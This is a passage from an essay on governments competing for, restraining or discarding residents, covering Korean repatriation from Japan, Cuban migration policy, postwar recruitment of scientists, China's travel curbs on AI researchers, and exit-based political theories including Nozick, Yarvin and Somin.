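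The International Committee of the Red Cross was supposed to confirm that everyone left freely. After North Korea objected, Japan agreed that Red Cross officials would question families together, in rooms with the doors taken off, where Chongryun's people might be listening. By the end of May 1960, 23,712 people had sailed, and only six had changed their minds in front of those officials. Many others withdrew earlier, and about a quarter of the 141,892 people who registered between 1959 and 1967 stayed in Japan.

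One man, whom Morris-Suzuki calls Mr Heo, had fled South Korea as a teenager for political reasons. In 1960 he told the Red Cross, in tears, that he would rather stay in Japan. His residence card was valid for another year, but nobody could promise that Japan would not deport him to South Korea when it ran out. He left for North Korea, apparently the next day, and the Japanese and North Korean governments could both count him as a volunteer.

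Other historians dispute Japan's share of the responsibility. Kikuchi Yoshiaki argues that North Korea and Chongryun turned a small humanitarian scheme into a mass movement, and that Morris-Suzuki relies too heavily on Red Cross documents. Park also thinks North Korea was the side that really wanted large numbers. The files from 1955 and 1956 are strong evidence that Japanese officials wanted a mass departure before North Korea did, but nothing on that scale happened until Kim agreed. Morris-Suzuki calls the project a co-production. The two governments could cooperate for different reasons, Japan because these residents cost it money and North Korea because it could put them on display.

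The emigrants found North Korea poorer than Japan. Their letters soon reached relatives in Japan, and departures fell from about 49,000 in 1960 to 22,800 in 1961 and 3,500 in 1962. Japanese officials had read some of the letters by late 1960 and secretly passed the information to allied governments, but they did not warn people still preparing to go. Japan also refused to let anyone come back. North Korea later grew suspicious of the newcomers, who knew what life was like elsewhere, and sent thousands of them to labour camps.

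Eiko Kawasaki sailed to North Korea at 17 and spent 43 years there before she escaped. In January 2026 a Tokyo court ordered North Korea to pay her and three other plaintiffs 22 million yen each, about $142,000, according to Human Rights Watch's *Japan Court Finds North Korea No ‘Paradise on Earth’* (2026). North Korea took no part in the case, and the plaintiffs will find it hard to collect the money.

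### Cubans after the Soviet collapse

If governments welcomed defectors mainly because of the Cold War rivalry, they should have become less welcoming when it ended. According to the publisher's description of Scott's *Defectors* on Indigo, defection all but disappeared after the Cold War. American law on Cubans allows a closer test, because Cuba stayed Communist after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

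The Cuban Adjustment Act of 1966 let Cubans whom the United States had admitted or paroled apply for permanent residence after two years in the country, later reduced to one. They did not have to prove persecution. By the mid-1970s Washington had also spent nearly $1 billion helping Cubans settle. Haitians fleeing a dictatorship friendly to the United States had no such law. In the 1980s the US Coast Guard stopped more than 22,000 of them at sea, and officials let fewer than 30 come ashore to seek asylum.

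The United States had become less welcoming to Cubans well before 1991. When the Mariel boats began arriving in 1980, President Carter promised "an open heart and open arms", but nine days later he was trying to stop the boats. Cubans who had already landed received a temporary status and had to wait until 1984 to use the Act of 1966. The United States also became less welcoming to Soviet emigrants, after demanding for years that Moscow let them go. When Moscow did so in the late 1980s, American officials ran short of money and began refusing some of them refugee status, until Congress intervened in 1989.

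The larger change for Cubans came in 1994, when President Clinton had the coastguard take those leaving on rafts to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay instead of Florida. In May 1995 he agreed to admit most of the people held there but to send back Cubans caught at sea from then on. Those who reached land could still stay, under a rule known as "wet foot, dry foot". President Obama abolished it in January 2017, along with a scheme that had admitted thousands of Cuban doctors who deserted their government's missions abroad.

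President Biden opened a temporary route into the United States in 2023, and about 110,000 Cubans used it before the Trump administration ended it in 2025. That year the administration also restricted travel from Cuba and suspended decisions on Cubans' applications for residence. These measures made the Cuban Adjustment Act of 1966 much less useful without repealing it.

The timing fits the legitimacy explanation only loosely. The United States became less welcoming in 1980, during the Cold War, because so many Cubans were arriving, and large numbers of arrivals could explain much of the change in 1994 as well. After 1991, Cuban American voters in Florida helped preserve part of the old policy for a generation. In 1996 Congress provided that the Act of 1966 would stay in force until Cuba had an elected government.

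American hostility to Cuba's government is stronger now than it was in 1995, yet Cubans find it harder to enter the United States. A government can therefore oppose another without wanting to take in its people. During the Cold War, much of the world was still choosing between two systems, and Cubans who fled by raft helped the United States argue that its system was better. Few countries are considering Cuba's system today, so new arrivals persuade hardly anyone.

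### The people who stayed

Some people who moved got money, visas or flats because states competed for them. The competition helped people who stayed at home less, because a government could also prevent embarrassing departures by guarding its border more closely. The Soviet Union mostly did that, and the United States was not always opposed. The Wilson Center's *Defectors*, a summary of Scott's book, describes how competition for defectors led the superpowers to collude over borders.

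Both sides also made some improvements at home. The Soviet pardon of 1955 invited emigrants back and freed tens of thousands of prisoners inside the country, though Stalin's successors were already emptying the camps for other reasons. In the United States, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court in 1952 that racial discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills", and asked it to rule against segregated schools. The Court did so in 1954. Three of the 21 Americans who went to China were black, and one of them, Clarence Adams, said racism at home was a reason. But the department was worried about opinion abroad, and hardly any black Americans were threatening to leave for a Communist country. Rivalry between states can restrain a government in this way without anyone moving.

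Koreans who stayed in Japan gained something from the competition between the two Koreas. The North Korean official who spoke to the East German diplomat said that Kim Il Sung had sent about 8.5 billion yen for their education, which would be roughly 14,000 yen for each of the 600,000. Japan had rejected North Korea's 1956 requests to give them better access to welfare and work. It gave Koreans a more secure status only gradually, after it established relations with South Korea in 1965. By then more than 80,000 people had sailed to North Korea.

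## States that compete for scientists, and what AI does to that contest

The governments that put defectors on display during the Cold War had a more practical reason to want scientists and engineers, who could build weapons for whichever state employed them. Each side gained by recruiting them and by keeping them from its rival. Governments now compete for AI researchers for similar reasons, while AI systems do a growing share of those researchers' work.

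### German specialists after 1945

In the summer of 1945, before handing part of central Germany to the Soviet Union, the US Army began moving scientists and technicians west. By 1947 it had evacuated an estimated 1,800 of them, with 3,700 relatives. The Americans had work for only a few. They sent most of the others to villages without laboratories, paid them an allowance and made them report to the police twice a week so that they could not slip away. The army supported them because the Soviet Union might otherwise have used their skills.

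The American recruitment programme, Operation Paperclip, brought more than 1,600 specialists to the United States between 1945 and 1959. The first came on short contracts, without visas or their families, but those who stayed could later bring their families and become citizens. President Truman had excluded active supporters of Nazism, but the officials in charge rewrote files to get around his order. Wernher von Braun became an American citizen in 1955, although he had been an SS officer and thousands of concentration camp prisoners had died making his V-2 rockets.

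The Soviet Union first hired Germans to work in its zone of Germany. Then, on 22 October 1946, soldiers and secret police put more than 2,500 specialists and about 4,000 relatives on trains to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government paid many of them well but made little use of the rocket engineers after 1947, once its own engineers had learned what they needed. Officials kept the Germans on unimportant work until their knowledge was out of date, and most went home in the 1950s. Britain listed 1,500 specialists to remove from Germany "whether they like it or not", mainly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Only about 100 of those it moved in 1946 and 1947 chose to work for Britain.

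Political suspicion could outweigh a scientist's usefulness. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer in California, had questioned von Braun for the US Army in 1945. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. He tried to go to China, but they kept him in the country for five years because he knew too much. They let him leave in 1955, during talks in which China released captured American airmen, and he later led China's missile programme.

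### Visas, grants and a $100,000 fee

China has spent heavily on recruiting scientists since starting its Thousand Talents programme in 2008. The programme attracted more than 7,000 people in its first decade, most of them Chinese scientists working abroad. China stopped publicising it after American officials began investigating participants. An American jury convicted one participant, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, in 2021 of lying about his Chinese contract. He took a post in Shenzhen in 2025. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor programme, Qiming, offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, then worth $420,000 to $700,000. China has published no total for its recruits.

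China's K visa, which took effect in October 2025, is for young foreign scientists and engineers. Applicants must meet conditions on age, education and experience but do not need an employer or an invitation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*. Wilde's *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* (2025) found that consulates had still not published an application procedure more than two months after the visa took effect. In October 2026 China was still having trouble attracting foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In 2025, 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States for every one who had moved the other way.

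The United States has meanwhile tried to make foreign workers more expensive. Employers hire many of their foreign engineers on H-1B visas, and the government issues 85,000 of these a year under its main quotas. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition for a worker outside the country. Over a visa's usual three years, the fee adds about 22% to the cost of employing someone who earns $150,000 a year, but only about 3% for someone who earns $1 million. It is therefore much more likely to deter companies from hiring ordinary engineers than from hiring leading AI researchers.

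In June 2026 a federal judge voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to revive it the next month (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). Trump renewed the order in September anyway and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). The government has also proposed a fee of $103,265 by ordinary regulation, according to a blog post (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

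It is hard to tell how many people the fee kept out. The Migration Policy Institute's *Temporary Visa Holders in the United States* (2026) reports that the United States issued fewer temporary visas in the 2025 financial year, and apparently fewer again in 2026. But those totals also include tourists and students, and other restrictions were in force.

European governments tried to recruit scientists after the Trump administration cut research grants. In May 2025 the European Union announced €500 million to attract researchers from abroad between 2025 and 2027. Britain set aside £54 million over five years to cover the moves and research of 60 to 80 people, or £675,000 to £900,000 each. Aix-Marseille University in France received almost 300 applications for about 20 places in its own scheme, so at least there, posts were scarcer than scientists willing to move.

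### Keeping AI specialists at home

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. Early in 2026 it extended the controls to DeepSeek, a private AI company, and by May to others such as Alibaba. People whose AI work officials consider strategically important now need approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that employers have asked top researchers to hand over their passports.

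In September China extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report. Officials plan to add more people to the list. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the government has not published the number of people affected.

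A public regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower. In the translation published by Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to three years but not this one, and officials need not tell her about the ban if doing so could affect national security. The lawyers 宋 and 管 conclude in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation does not generally require people to get permission to leave. The approval system for AI specialists therefore seems to rest mainly on unpublished instructions.

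Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after the American company Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company based in Singapore but founded by Chinese engineers. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls, cites reports that in March China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. China blocked the sale in April, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

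The game between a citizen and a government can include this fear of helping a rival. Let D be the harm to the government if a researcher takes her knowledge abroad. If it ignores her protest and she leaves, it gets 1 − D instead of 1, so it gives way if

L > 1 − D.

Suppose L is 0.4 and D is 0.8. The government gives way, because 0.4 is more than 0.2, although it would have let the researcher go if no rival had wanted her. If it can close the border to her, it keeps both her and what it took, worth 1.4 together. It will do this whenever stopping her reduces that total by less than 1. Rivalry therefore gives the government a reason to treat her better, but a stronger reason to stop her from leaving.

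Such controls may also drive away the people they are meant to keep, as heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests. Bloomberg's report adds that ambitious specialists may decide to leave early in their careers. Students have good reason to go before the government considers them important enough to stop.

### What a recruit adds

In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023), Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that recruits to the Thousand Talents branch for younger scientists were very good but generally not the best of their generation. After moving to China, the recruits published more than similar scientists who stayed abroad. Most of the increase was in papers that listed the recruit last, the usual place for the head of a laboratory.

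The researchers attribute the gain to larger grants and larger teams. So China was paying for a laboratory as well as a person, and a scientist already in China might have done nearly as well with the same money. The comparison also can't entirely rule out that the people who accepted were those who expected to benefit most. And a count of papers doesn't measure whether recruiting scientists deprived a rival of them, which mattered most to the armies of 1945.

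Governments sometimes recruit people purely for prestige. In 2003 Qatar gave citizenship to the Kenyan runner Stephen Cherono, reportedly with a promise of $1,000 a month for life. Within weeks he won a world title for Qatar under the name Saif Saaeed Shaheen. Another Kenyan, Leonard Mucheru, ran for Bahrain as Mushir Salem Jawher. When he won a marathon in Israel in 2007, Bahrain took away his citizenship, and he went back to Kenya.

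### Whether governments will still need experts

States that compete for AI researchers assume that the researchers' work will stay valuable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the models' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. Another year at that pace would multiply it by ten, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

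The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so their forecast depends heavily on whether that estimate is right.

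Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. However, two models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

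These results are compatible because METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while Epoch's tasks also required judgement about what was worth finding. Governments may have to recruit people for that judgement longer than for other skills. But the best model in Epoch's test scored 82% against the group's standard, and the remaining gap is small given how fast models are improving.

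Young researchers may leave research before AI replaces them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. They were reporting expectations, and many may stay. If they leave, governments will have fewer experienced mathematicians to compete for in ten years, whether or not they still need them.

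### Three paths for the demand

Governments' demand for scientists could narrow to a few who direct AI systems. The Chinese recruits produced more because they led larger teams, and AI could replace most of a team. If AI allowed ten of a state institute's 200 researchers to produce the same work as all 200, those ten would become more valuable to the government, and the other 190 would lose the value their research gave them. Because research would be cheaper, the government might instead keep all 200 and do twenty times as much. It would then need enough computing power for all of them, so a country with few data centres would probably keep only a few people.

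Demand for experts' work could also end. If AI chose the problems, ran the experiments and judged the results better than any person, governments would have no economic reason to recruit physicists. Europe's grants would no longer attract people whose work it needed, and China would have little reason to restrict its engineers' travel once their knowledge was out of date. Demand could end soon after a period in which a few directors were worth more than ever, so high salaries today are poor evidence that it will last.

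In the remaining scenario, governments would want people for something other than their skill, such as trust, secrets or fame. Each of these would affect a person's power to leave differently.

| Why the government wants her | Would another state want her? | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| It trusts her to oversee AI systems or weapons | Perhaps not, since it may suspect her of spying | Valued at home, with little chance of similar work abroad |
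| She knows secrets | Yes, until they are out of date | Her government has a strong reason to stop her leaving |
| She is famous | Yes, while her fame lasts | She can leave, but may lose favour if she embarrasses her hosts |

Only fame reliably gives someone both a government that wants to keep her and somewhere else to go, and very few people are famous enough.

### What the competition does for everyone else

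While the victors of 1945 competed for German engineers, they also agreed at Potsdam to the removal of Germans from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. About 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe in those years. The United States and the Soviet Union recruited or seized about 4,100 specialists. Neither government had to treat the expellees any better to obtain von Braun or his colleagues.

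A government can usually give a valued scientist what she wants without giving it to anyone else. It can offer her a higher salary, a visa, a laboratory and a place for her child at a good school. The Soviet Union supplied its closed nuclear towns with food that was hard to find elsewhere. Other residents benefit only when she wants something the government cannot easily provide for her alone, such as clean air or honest courts.

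The rest could gain some protection if the experts cared how the government treated them. Suppose a country has 5,000 experts, each worth $20 million a year to the government, or $100 billion in all. It is considering a cut of $1,000 a year in support for each of its 50 million other residents, which would save $50 billion. The threat of departures prevents the cut only if

share of experts who would leave > saving ÷ total value of the experts.

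In this case, more than half of the experts would have to be ready to leave to deter the government from making the cut. A cut of $3,000 would save $150 billion, and the government would make that cut even if every expert left.

The government could also pay the experts to accept the cut. Paying each of them an extra $2 million would cost $10 billion, so the government would still save $40 billion. The experts could therefore restrain the government only if enough of them cared enough to refuse the money at the same time. They would also have to be free to leave, and the Chinese specialists who have given up their passports are not.

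The Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov did care about other people's treatment. In 1981, while confined to Gorky, he went on hunger strike for 17 days until the authorities let his stepson's fiancée join her future husband in America. By then his fame probably helped him more than his physics, since his death would have been a scandal abroad. In December 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned to tell him he could return to Moscow, and Sakharov asked him to release other political prisoners. The government freed about 140 early the next year, but it might have done so without his request because it also wanted better relations with the West.

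## Plans that rely on exit and the resident nobody wants

A leading AI researcher can bargain with her government because other governments want her too. Some political thinkers would give everyone the same bargaining power by dividing a country, or the world, into many small jurisdictions that people could join and leave. Anyone who designs such a system has to decide what happens to a person no jurisdiction wants.

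### Nozick's competing associations

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out the most careful version in 1974, in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines that anyone can create a world, fill it with people and live there, and that those people can leave and create worlds of their own. A would-be tyrant soon ends up alone, because everyone else would be better off leaving for an identical world without him.

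An association in this scheme admits a newcomer only if

what its members gain from her presence ≥ what they give up to her.

If one association offers a resident much less than she contributes, another can outbid it and still gain. With enough bidders, she ends up with about as much as she contributes. Nozick compares the associations to firms competing for a worker.

Suppose there are three associations and two people looking for a home.

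| Association | What Ann would add | What Ben would add | Cost of Ben's food and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing village | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Market town | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Farm | 30 | 0 | 10 |

The village gets Ann by offering a little over 40, which the town can't match. If a fourth association also valued her at 50, she could get nearly the full 50. Each of the three would lose 10 by admitting Ben, so none does, and adding more associations like them would not help him.

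Nozick accepts that no association will take in someone who takes more from it than he adds, with some exceptions. Ann can give Ben part of her share, or a whole association can agree on another principle, such as equal division. If five people who each add 50 share equally with Ben, everyone gets about 42. They must all agree, because anyone who would rather have 50 can leave and join people who think the same. After one departure the others get 40 each, and after two they get 37.5, so each departure gives the rest more reason to leave.

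Nozick also points out that a person may gain a great deal from living among others while burdening them very little. Ben might value the village's company and safe streets, and enjoy them without taking anything from anybody, but he still needs someone to pay for his food.

In Nozick's imaginary worlds, people who dislike Ben's presence can leave and recreate their world without him. Nozick treats this as equivalent to refusing to admit Ben. On real land, where nobody can recreate the village elsewhere, the other residents would make Ben leave instead. In the rest of his book, Nozick defends rights against force and theft, which would protect Ben from robbery but would not oblige anyone to feed him.

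### Yarvin's states for profit

The American writer Curtis Yarvin, using the name Mencius Moldbug, proposed a world of small states run as companies in *Patchwork* (2008, reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*). Shareholders own each state and appoint a chief executive with absolute power. The state makes money by attracting people who will pay to live there. Residents have no vote, and robot armies could crush any revolt, but a contract lets residents leave with their property and dependants. Yarvin admits that nobody can enforce this contract against a sovereign state, and relies on the state's need for a good reputation to make it comply.

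Yarvin raises the problem of unwanted people himself. He uses the word "wards" for residents who can't earn a living, whom no guardian will support and no other state will take. After a joke about turning them into fuel for buses, he describes his aim as "a humane alternative to genocide". He proposes sealing each ward permanently in a cell with a virtual-reality headset or something like it. He doubts states would have to do this often, because charities could adopt people first. He expects San Francisco to have a few thousand wards at most, but thinks many other parts of the world have far more people who would be a pure liability to whoever owned the land.

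His reason for not killing wards is that nobody would want to live in a city that did. Their safety therefore depends on the feelings of the residents who pay. Suppose a city has 1,000 wards who cost $30,000 a year each, and it makes $10,000 a year from each paying resident. Getting rid of the wards would save $30 million a year, but the city would lose money overall if more than 3,000 paying residents left in disgust. Now suppose AI has left 900,000 people without an income, and only 100,000 still pay. The wards would cost $27 billion a year, and the paying residents would bring in $1 billion. The owners would gain by getting rid of the wards even if every paying resident left.

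### Somin on voting with one's feet

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, makes a more moderate case for letting people choose where to live, within federations and between countries. In *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet*, he estimates that one vote has about a one in sixty million chance of deciding an American presidential election. A person who moves is certain to change which government she lives under, so she has more reason than a voter to find out how each government performs.

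One objection is that poor people can't afford to move. Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, replies that American households with incomes under $5,000 a year were twice as likely as the whole population to move to another state. He suggests that they have less property to tie them down. Some of them may have been students or people between jobs, so the figure doesn't show that moving is easy for people who stay poor. Writing for the Mercatus Center (2020), Somin accepts that poor Americans have become less mobile in recent decades, and blames restrictive zoning and licensing rules. He would give more power to towns, since moving to the next town is cheaper than moving to another state. He wants constitutional protection instead for land and for people who would find it unusually hard to move.

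These answers address how hard it is to leave, but not the chance that no place will let a person in. More than a million black Americans left the South between 1880 and 1920, and Somin uses them to show that people with little money or schooling can escape a bad government. But northern employers wanted workers, and northern states could not close their borders. When poor farm families headed west in the 1930s, California tried to keep them out. Under a law against helping paupers enter the state, it convicted Fred Edwards of bringing his unemployed brother-in-law from Texas. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *Edwards v. California* (1941). In *Libertarianism and Federalism* (2014), Somin agrees that free movement often needs a central authority to enforce it.

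Somin also argues that people benefit from a choice of governments even if no government is trying to attract them, because places differ and each person can pick the one that suits her best. The legal scholar Rick Hills objects that if officials have no reason to care about newcomers, people will overcrowd the well-run places or find that good policies don't last. In a blog post, *Does effective foot voting depend on ballot box voting?*, Somin answers that established policies are hard to change, that many jurisdictions would have room, and that officials want the tax revenue newcomers bring. The last answer fails for newcomers who bring none. Somin finds that regional governments have little reason to compete for residents when most of their money comes from the central government. A government funded mainly by taxes on data centres would have just as little reason to compete for them.

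### One generous host

Taylor (2017) argues in *Exit Left* that exit protects people from arbitrary power only if they have the means to leave and somewhere to go. AI could help with both. If it made food, medicine and teaching very cheap, a single rich country could take in everyone whom other governments mistreated, out of kindness or for the prestige. In Nozick's inequality, what members give up to a newcomer would shrink almost to nothing, so they would admit Ben even if they only slightly liked his company.

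The money might well be available. Suppose a decent life costs $2,000 a year per person, apart from land. Norway's oil fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, and 3% of that each year is $60 billion, enough to support 30 million people, or more than five times Norway's population.

Norway would also have physical room for them. At Singapore's density of about 8,000 people per square kilometre, 30 million people would fit into about 1% of the country. But land near jobs, friends and the sea would stay scarce when other things became cheap, so rents would rise, which would benefit local owners and hurt local tenants. AI doctors and teachers could prevent crowding in clinics and schools, but beaches would still get more crowded.

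Security is a harder problem because hostile governments could exploit the offer. Castro put prisoners on the boats from Mariel, and in 2021 Belarus brought in thousands of people from the Middle East and pushed them towards the Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian borders. A host would have to screen arrivals, and some of the people it turned away would be in danger.

The host's voters are probably the greatest obstacle. In 2015 about 163,000 people, equal to 1.6% of the population, applied for asylum in Sweden, then one of the most generous countries in Europe. That November the government announced it would cut asylum protections to the minimum the European Union allowed, and in 2016 only about 29,000 people applied. Border closures elsewhere in Europe explain part of the fall. Making newcomers cheap to support would remove one of the voters' complaints, but not their worries about housing,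 crime or culture.

A host that took in 30 million people would also have to decide whether to let them vote. If it did, the new voters would outnumber its existing citizens. Without the vote, the newcomers would depend on the goodwill of officials they could not remove, and with only one host in the world, they could not threaten to go elsewhere. A host that wanted prestige might also stop before taking everyone. The United States did this in 1957, when it wound down its programme for Hungarian refugees with tens of thousands still in camps.

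Even a reliable host would rescue people without restraining the governments they fled. It would raise E, the value of leaving, but not L, the value a government places on keeping a resident. If L were negative, the government would welcome having somewhere to send that resident. A single host could plausibly take hundreds of thousands of persecuted people, perhaps a few million, but it is much less likely to take everyone whom other governments no longer want.

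### Seats and votes that depend on population

A higher authority could give governments a reason to want people they would otherwise reject, instead of finding those people somewhere else to go. The United States uses political power as the incentive. It divides the 435 seats in the House of Representatives among the states according to a census every ten years, which counts children, foreigners and prisoners as well as voters. The rule costs taxpayers almost nothing, but a state can gain a seat only if another state loses one. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents.

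U.S. House seats are apportioned by population, so states try to get their residents counted. California spent $187 million to persuade its residents to take part in the 2020 census. Apportionment gives states a much weaker reason to treat residents well, since an average seat represents about 761,000 people and one unhappy family's departure is very unlikely to change a state's number of seats. A governor may also prefer to lose residents who vote for the other party, as Mayor Curley did in Boston.

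The worst abuses involved people who could not leave. The original constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people, so the slave states gained seats in Congress from people they gave no rights. After abolition those states could count black residents in full, and by the early twentieth century they had stopped most of them from voting but kept the seats. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, a state that denies men the vote should lose seats, but Congress has never applied this penalty.

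The census also counts prisoners at the prison rather than at home, although nearly all states forbid them to vote while imprisoned. In Anamosa, Iowa, about 1,300 of the 1,400 people in one city council ward were inmates of the state prison, and in 2005 a man won the ward's seat with two write-in votes. Most prisoners are held in their home state, so the practice moves power between districts more than between states. New York, Maryland and several other states now count prisoners at their home addresses when they draw districts.

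The European Union uses population in a similar way. Most laws need the support of 55% of its member governments, representing at least 65% of its people. An extra million residents would add about 0.2 percentage points to a country's weight. That is too little to influence policy much, and no government seems to have set its migration rules to gain votes in the Council.

### Money for each resident

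A grant for each resident can give a government a stronger reason to want people. Suppose a central government pays each town $30,000 a year per resident, and decent services for Ben cost $26,000. The town gains $4,000 if it provides them, but $25,000 if it spends only $5,000 on him. If Ben can't leave, the town therefore has a strong financial reason to neglect him. If he can, a neighbouring town can offer him $10,000 worth of services and still gain $20,000, and a third can offer more. Competition would bring spending on Ben close to the full $30,000, as in Tiebout's model of towns competing for households, even though Ben pays no tax.

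Grants per head have also led governments to dispute population counts. Nigeria shares federal revenue, much of it from oil, among its states by a formula that gives population a weight of 30%. Its governments threw out the censuses of 1962 and 1973 after regions accused one another of inflating their numbers. In 2006 the national census counted 9 million people in Lagos State, while the state's own count was 17.5 million. Germany has had milder disputes. Its 2011 census counted about 180,000 fewer people in Berlin than the city's registers did, and Berlin lost roughly €470 million a year in transfers, or €2,600 for each person by which its count fell. Berlin challenged the census in the Constitutional Court and lost.

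Highsmith (2019) argues in *The Implications of Inequality for Fiscal Federalism* that the federal government should pay for local public schools in the United States. Towns would then have less reason to keep out families in cheap houses. But a school funded per pupil can collect money for pupils it barely teaches. Ohio paid an online school, the Electronic Classroom of Tomorrow, for about 15,300 full-time pupils in 2015–16. When the state checked, the school could document enough teaching for only about 6,300. Ohio demanded $60 million back, and the school closed in 2018.

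A flat payment also gives schools a reason to prefer pupils who cost less to teach. Chile introduced school vouchers in 1981, and many private schools selected their pupils and charged fees on top of the voucher. Since 2008 it has paid participating schools about 50% more for each poor pupil and barred them from charging those pupils fees. Poor children's test scores rose afterwards, though economists disagree about how much of the rise the policy caused. Grants for residents would need similar adjustments, or towns would compete for healthy young people and avoid anyone who needed constant care.

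### A dividend that moves with its owner

A central government could also pay people directly. In *The Case for Place-Based Liberalism*, Quigley proposes replacing many federal grants to American states and towns with a basic income that people keep wherever they live in the country. Towns would then have to govern competently or lose residents. A share of AI income that people kept when they moved abroad would extend this idea to countries. Alaska's oil dividend works differently, because people lose it when they leave the state for good.

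Like the man who lived on foreign dividends, a woman with a portable dividend of $20,000 a year would pay her host $4,000 a year through a 25% consumption tax. If her public services cost $10,000, the host would lose $6,000. It would break even if her dividend were $50,000, or if she paid for most of the services herself.

Countries already compete for foreign pensioners, who are in much the same position. Panama gives residence to foreigners with a lifetime pension of at least $1,000 a month. From 2009 Portugal let new residents receive foreign pensions tax-free for ten years. Finland and Sweden objected that their pensioners were escaping tax altogether, and both ended their tax treaties with Portugal. Portugal has since closed the scheme to newcomers.

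A portable dividend works only if somebody keeps paying people after they leave. Britain pays its state pension abroad but does not raise it each year for about 450,000 pensioners in countries such as Australia and Canada. Nicaragua stopped paying some of its exiles. A government that received most of the world's AI income would have even less reason to keep paying foreigners. People would be safer if they owned shares in many companies in several countries, since no single government could cancel all of them.

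Hosts could also abuse the arrangement. They could raise fees until they had taken most of the dividend, or keep collecting it by stopping people from leaving. The payer could discourage this by sending the money to an account abroad and suspending payments to any country that blocked exit, but the suspension would also hurt the people it was meant to protect.

### Who could enforce these rules

Nearly all the rules that have worked operate inside a state or union whose courts have authority over the governments bound by those rules. The Supreme Court could make California admit paupers, and Ohio could demand its money back from a school. Enforcement still depends on politics. Congress, for example, never reduced the southern states' seats in the House. Members of the European Union accept its court's rulings by treaty and can leave the union.

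A state that pays another state can withhold the money. In 2016 the European Union promised Turkey up to €6 billion to support Syrian refugees, or roughly €2,000 for each one there, and Turkey agreed to stop boats from crossing to Greece. The money paid for schools, clinics and cash allowances. Turkey also learned from the deal how much Europe wanted the refugees to stay there. In February 2020 Turkey announced that it would no longer stop them from heading for Europe, and thousands went to the Greek border.

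Turkey needed the money, but a state with a large AI income might not. To make it keep its residents and treat them decently, other governments would have to control something else it wanted, such as computer chips, minerals or military protection. They would also have to be willing to withhold it for the sake of people they might not want to admit themselves.

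## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each row of the table covers one group of people, what it was worth to its rulers, and what happened when its members left or tried to leave. The rulers include landlords as well as governments.

| People | What rulers gained from them | What they cost | Policy on departure | Did a receiving state want them? | Those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
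| Highland tenants to about 1815 | Soldiers, kelp labour, pride | Land let below its value | Obstructed | Yes | Small crofts, some rent cuts |
| Highland tenants from the 1820s | Small rents | Famine relief, land wanted for sheep | Allowed, then paid for or forced | Yes | Evictions, overcrowding |
| Kenmare paupers | Almost nothing | £5 a year each | Paid for | New York let them in | An emptier workhouse |
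| British convicts | Little | Prisons | Forced | Employers did, other colonists did not | Little change |
| Nicaraguan opponents | Property to seize | Political danger | Forced, return barred | Several states, out of sympathy | More arrests |
| Belarusian prisoners | Relief from sanctions | Political danger | Mostly forced | Lithuania and others, out of sympathy | Curfews, more arrests |
| Naturalised Kuwaitis | Little revenue | Public salaries and subsidies | Lost citizenship, but most need not leave | Few | Fear of being next |
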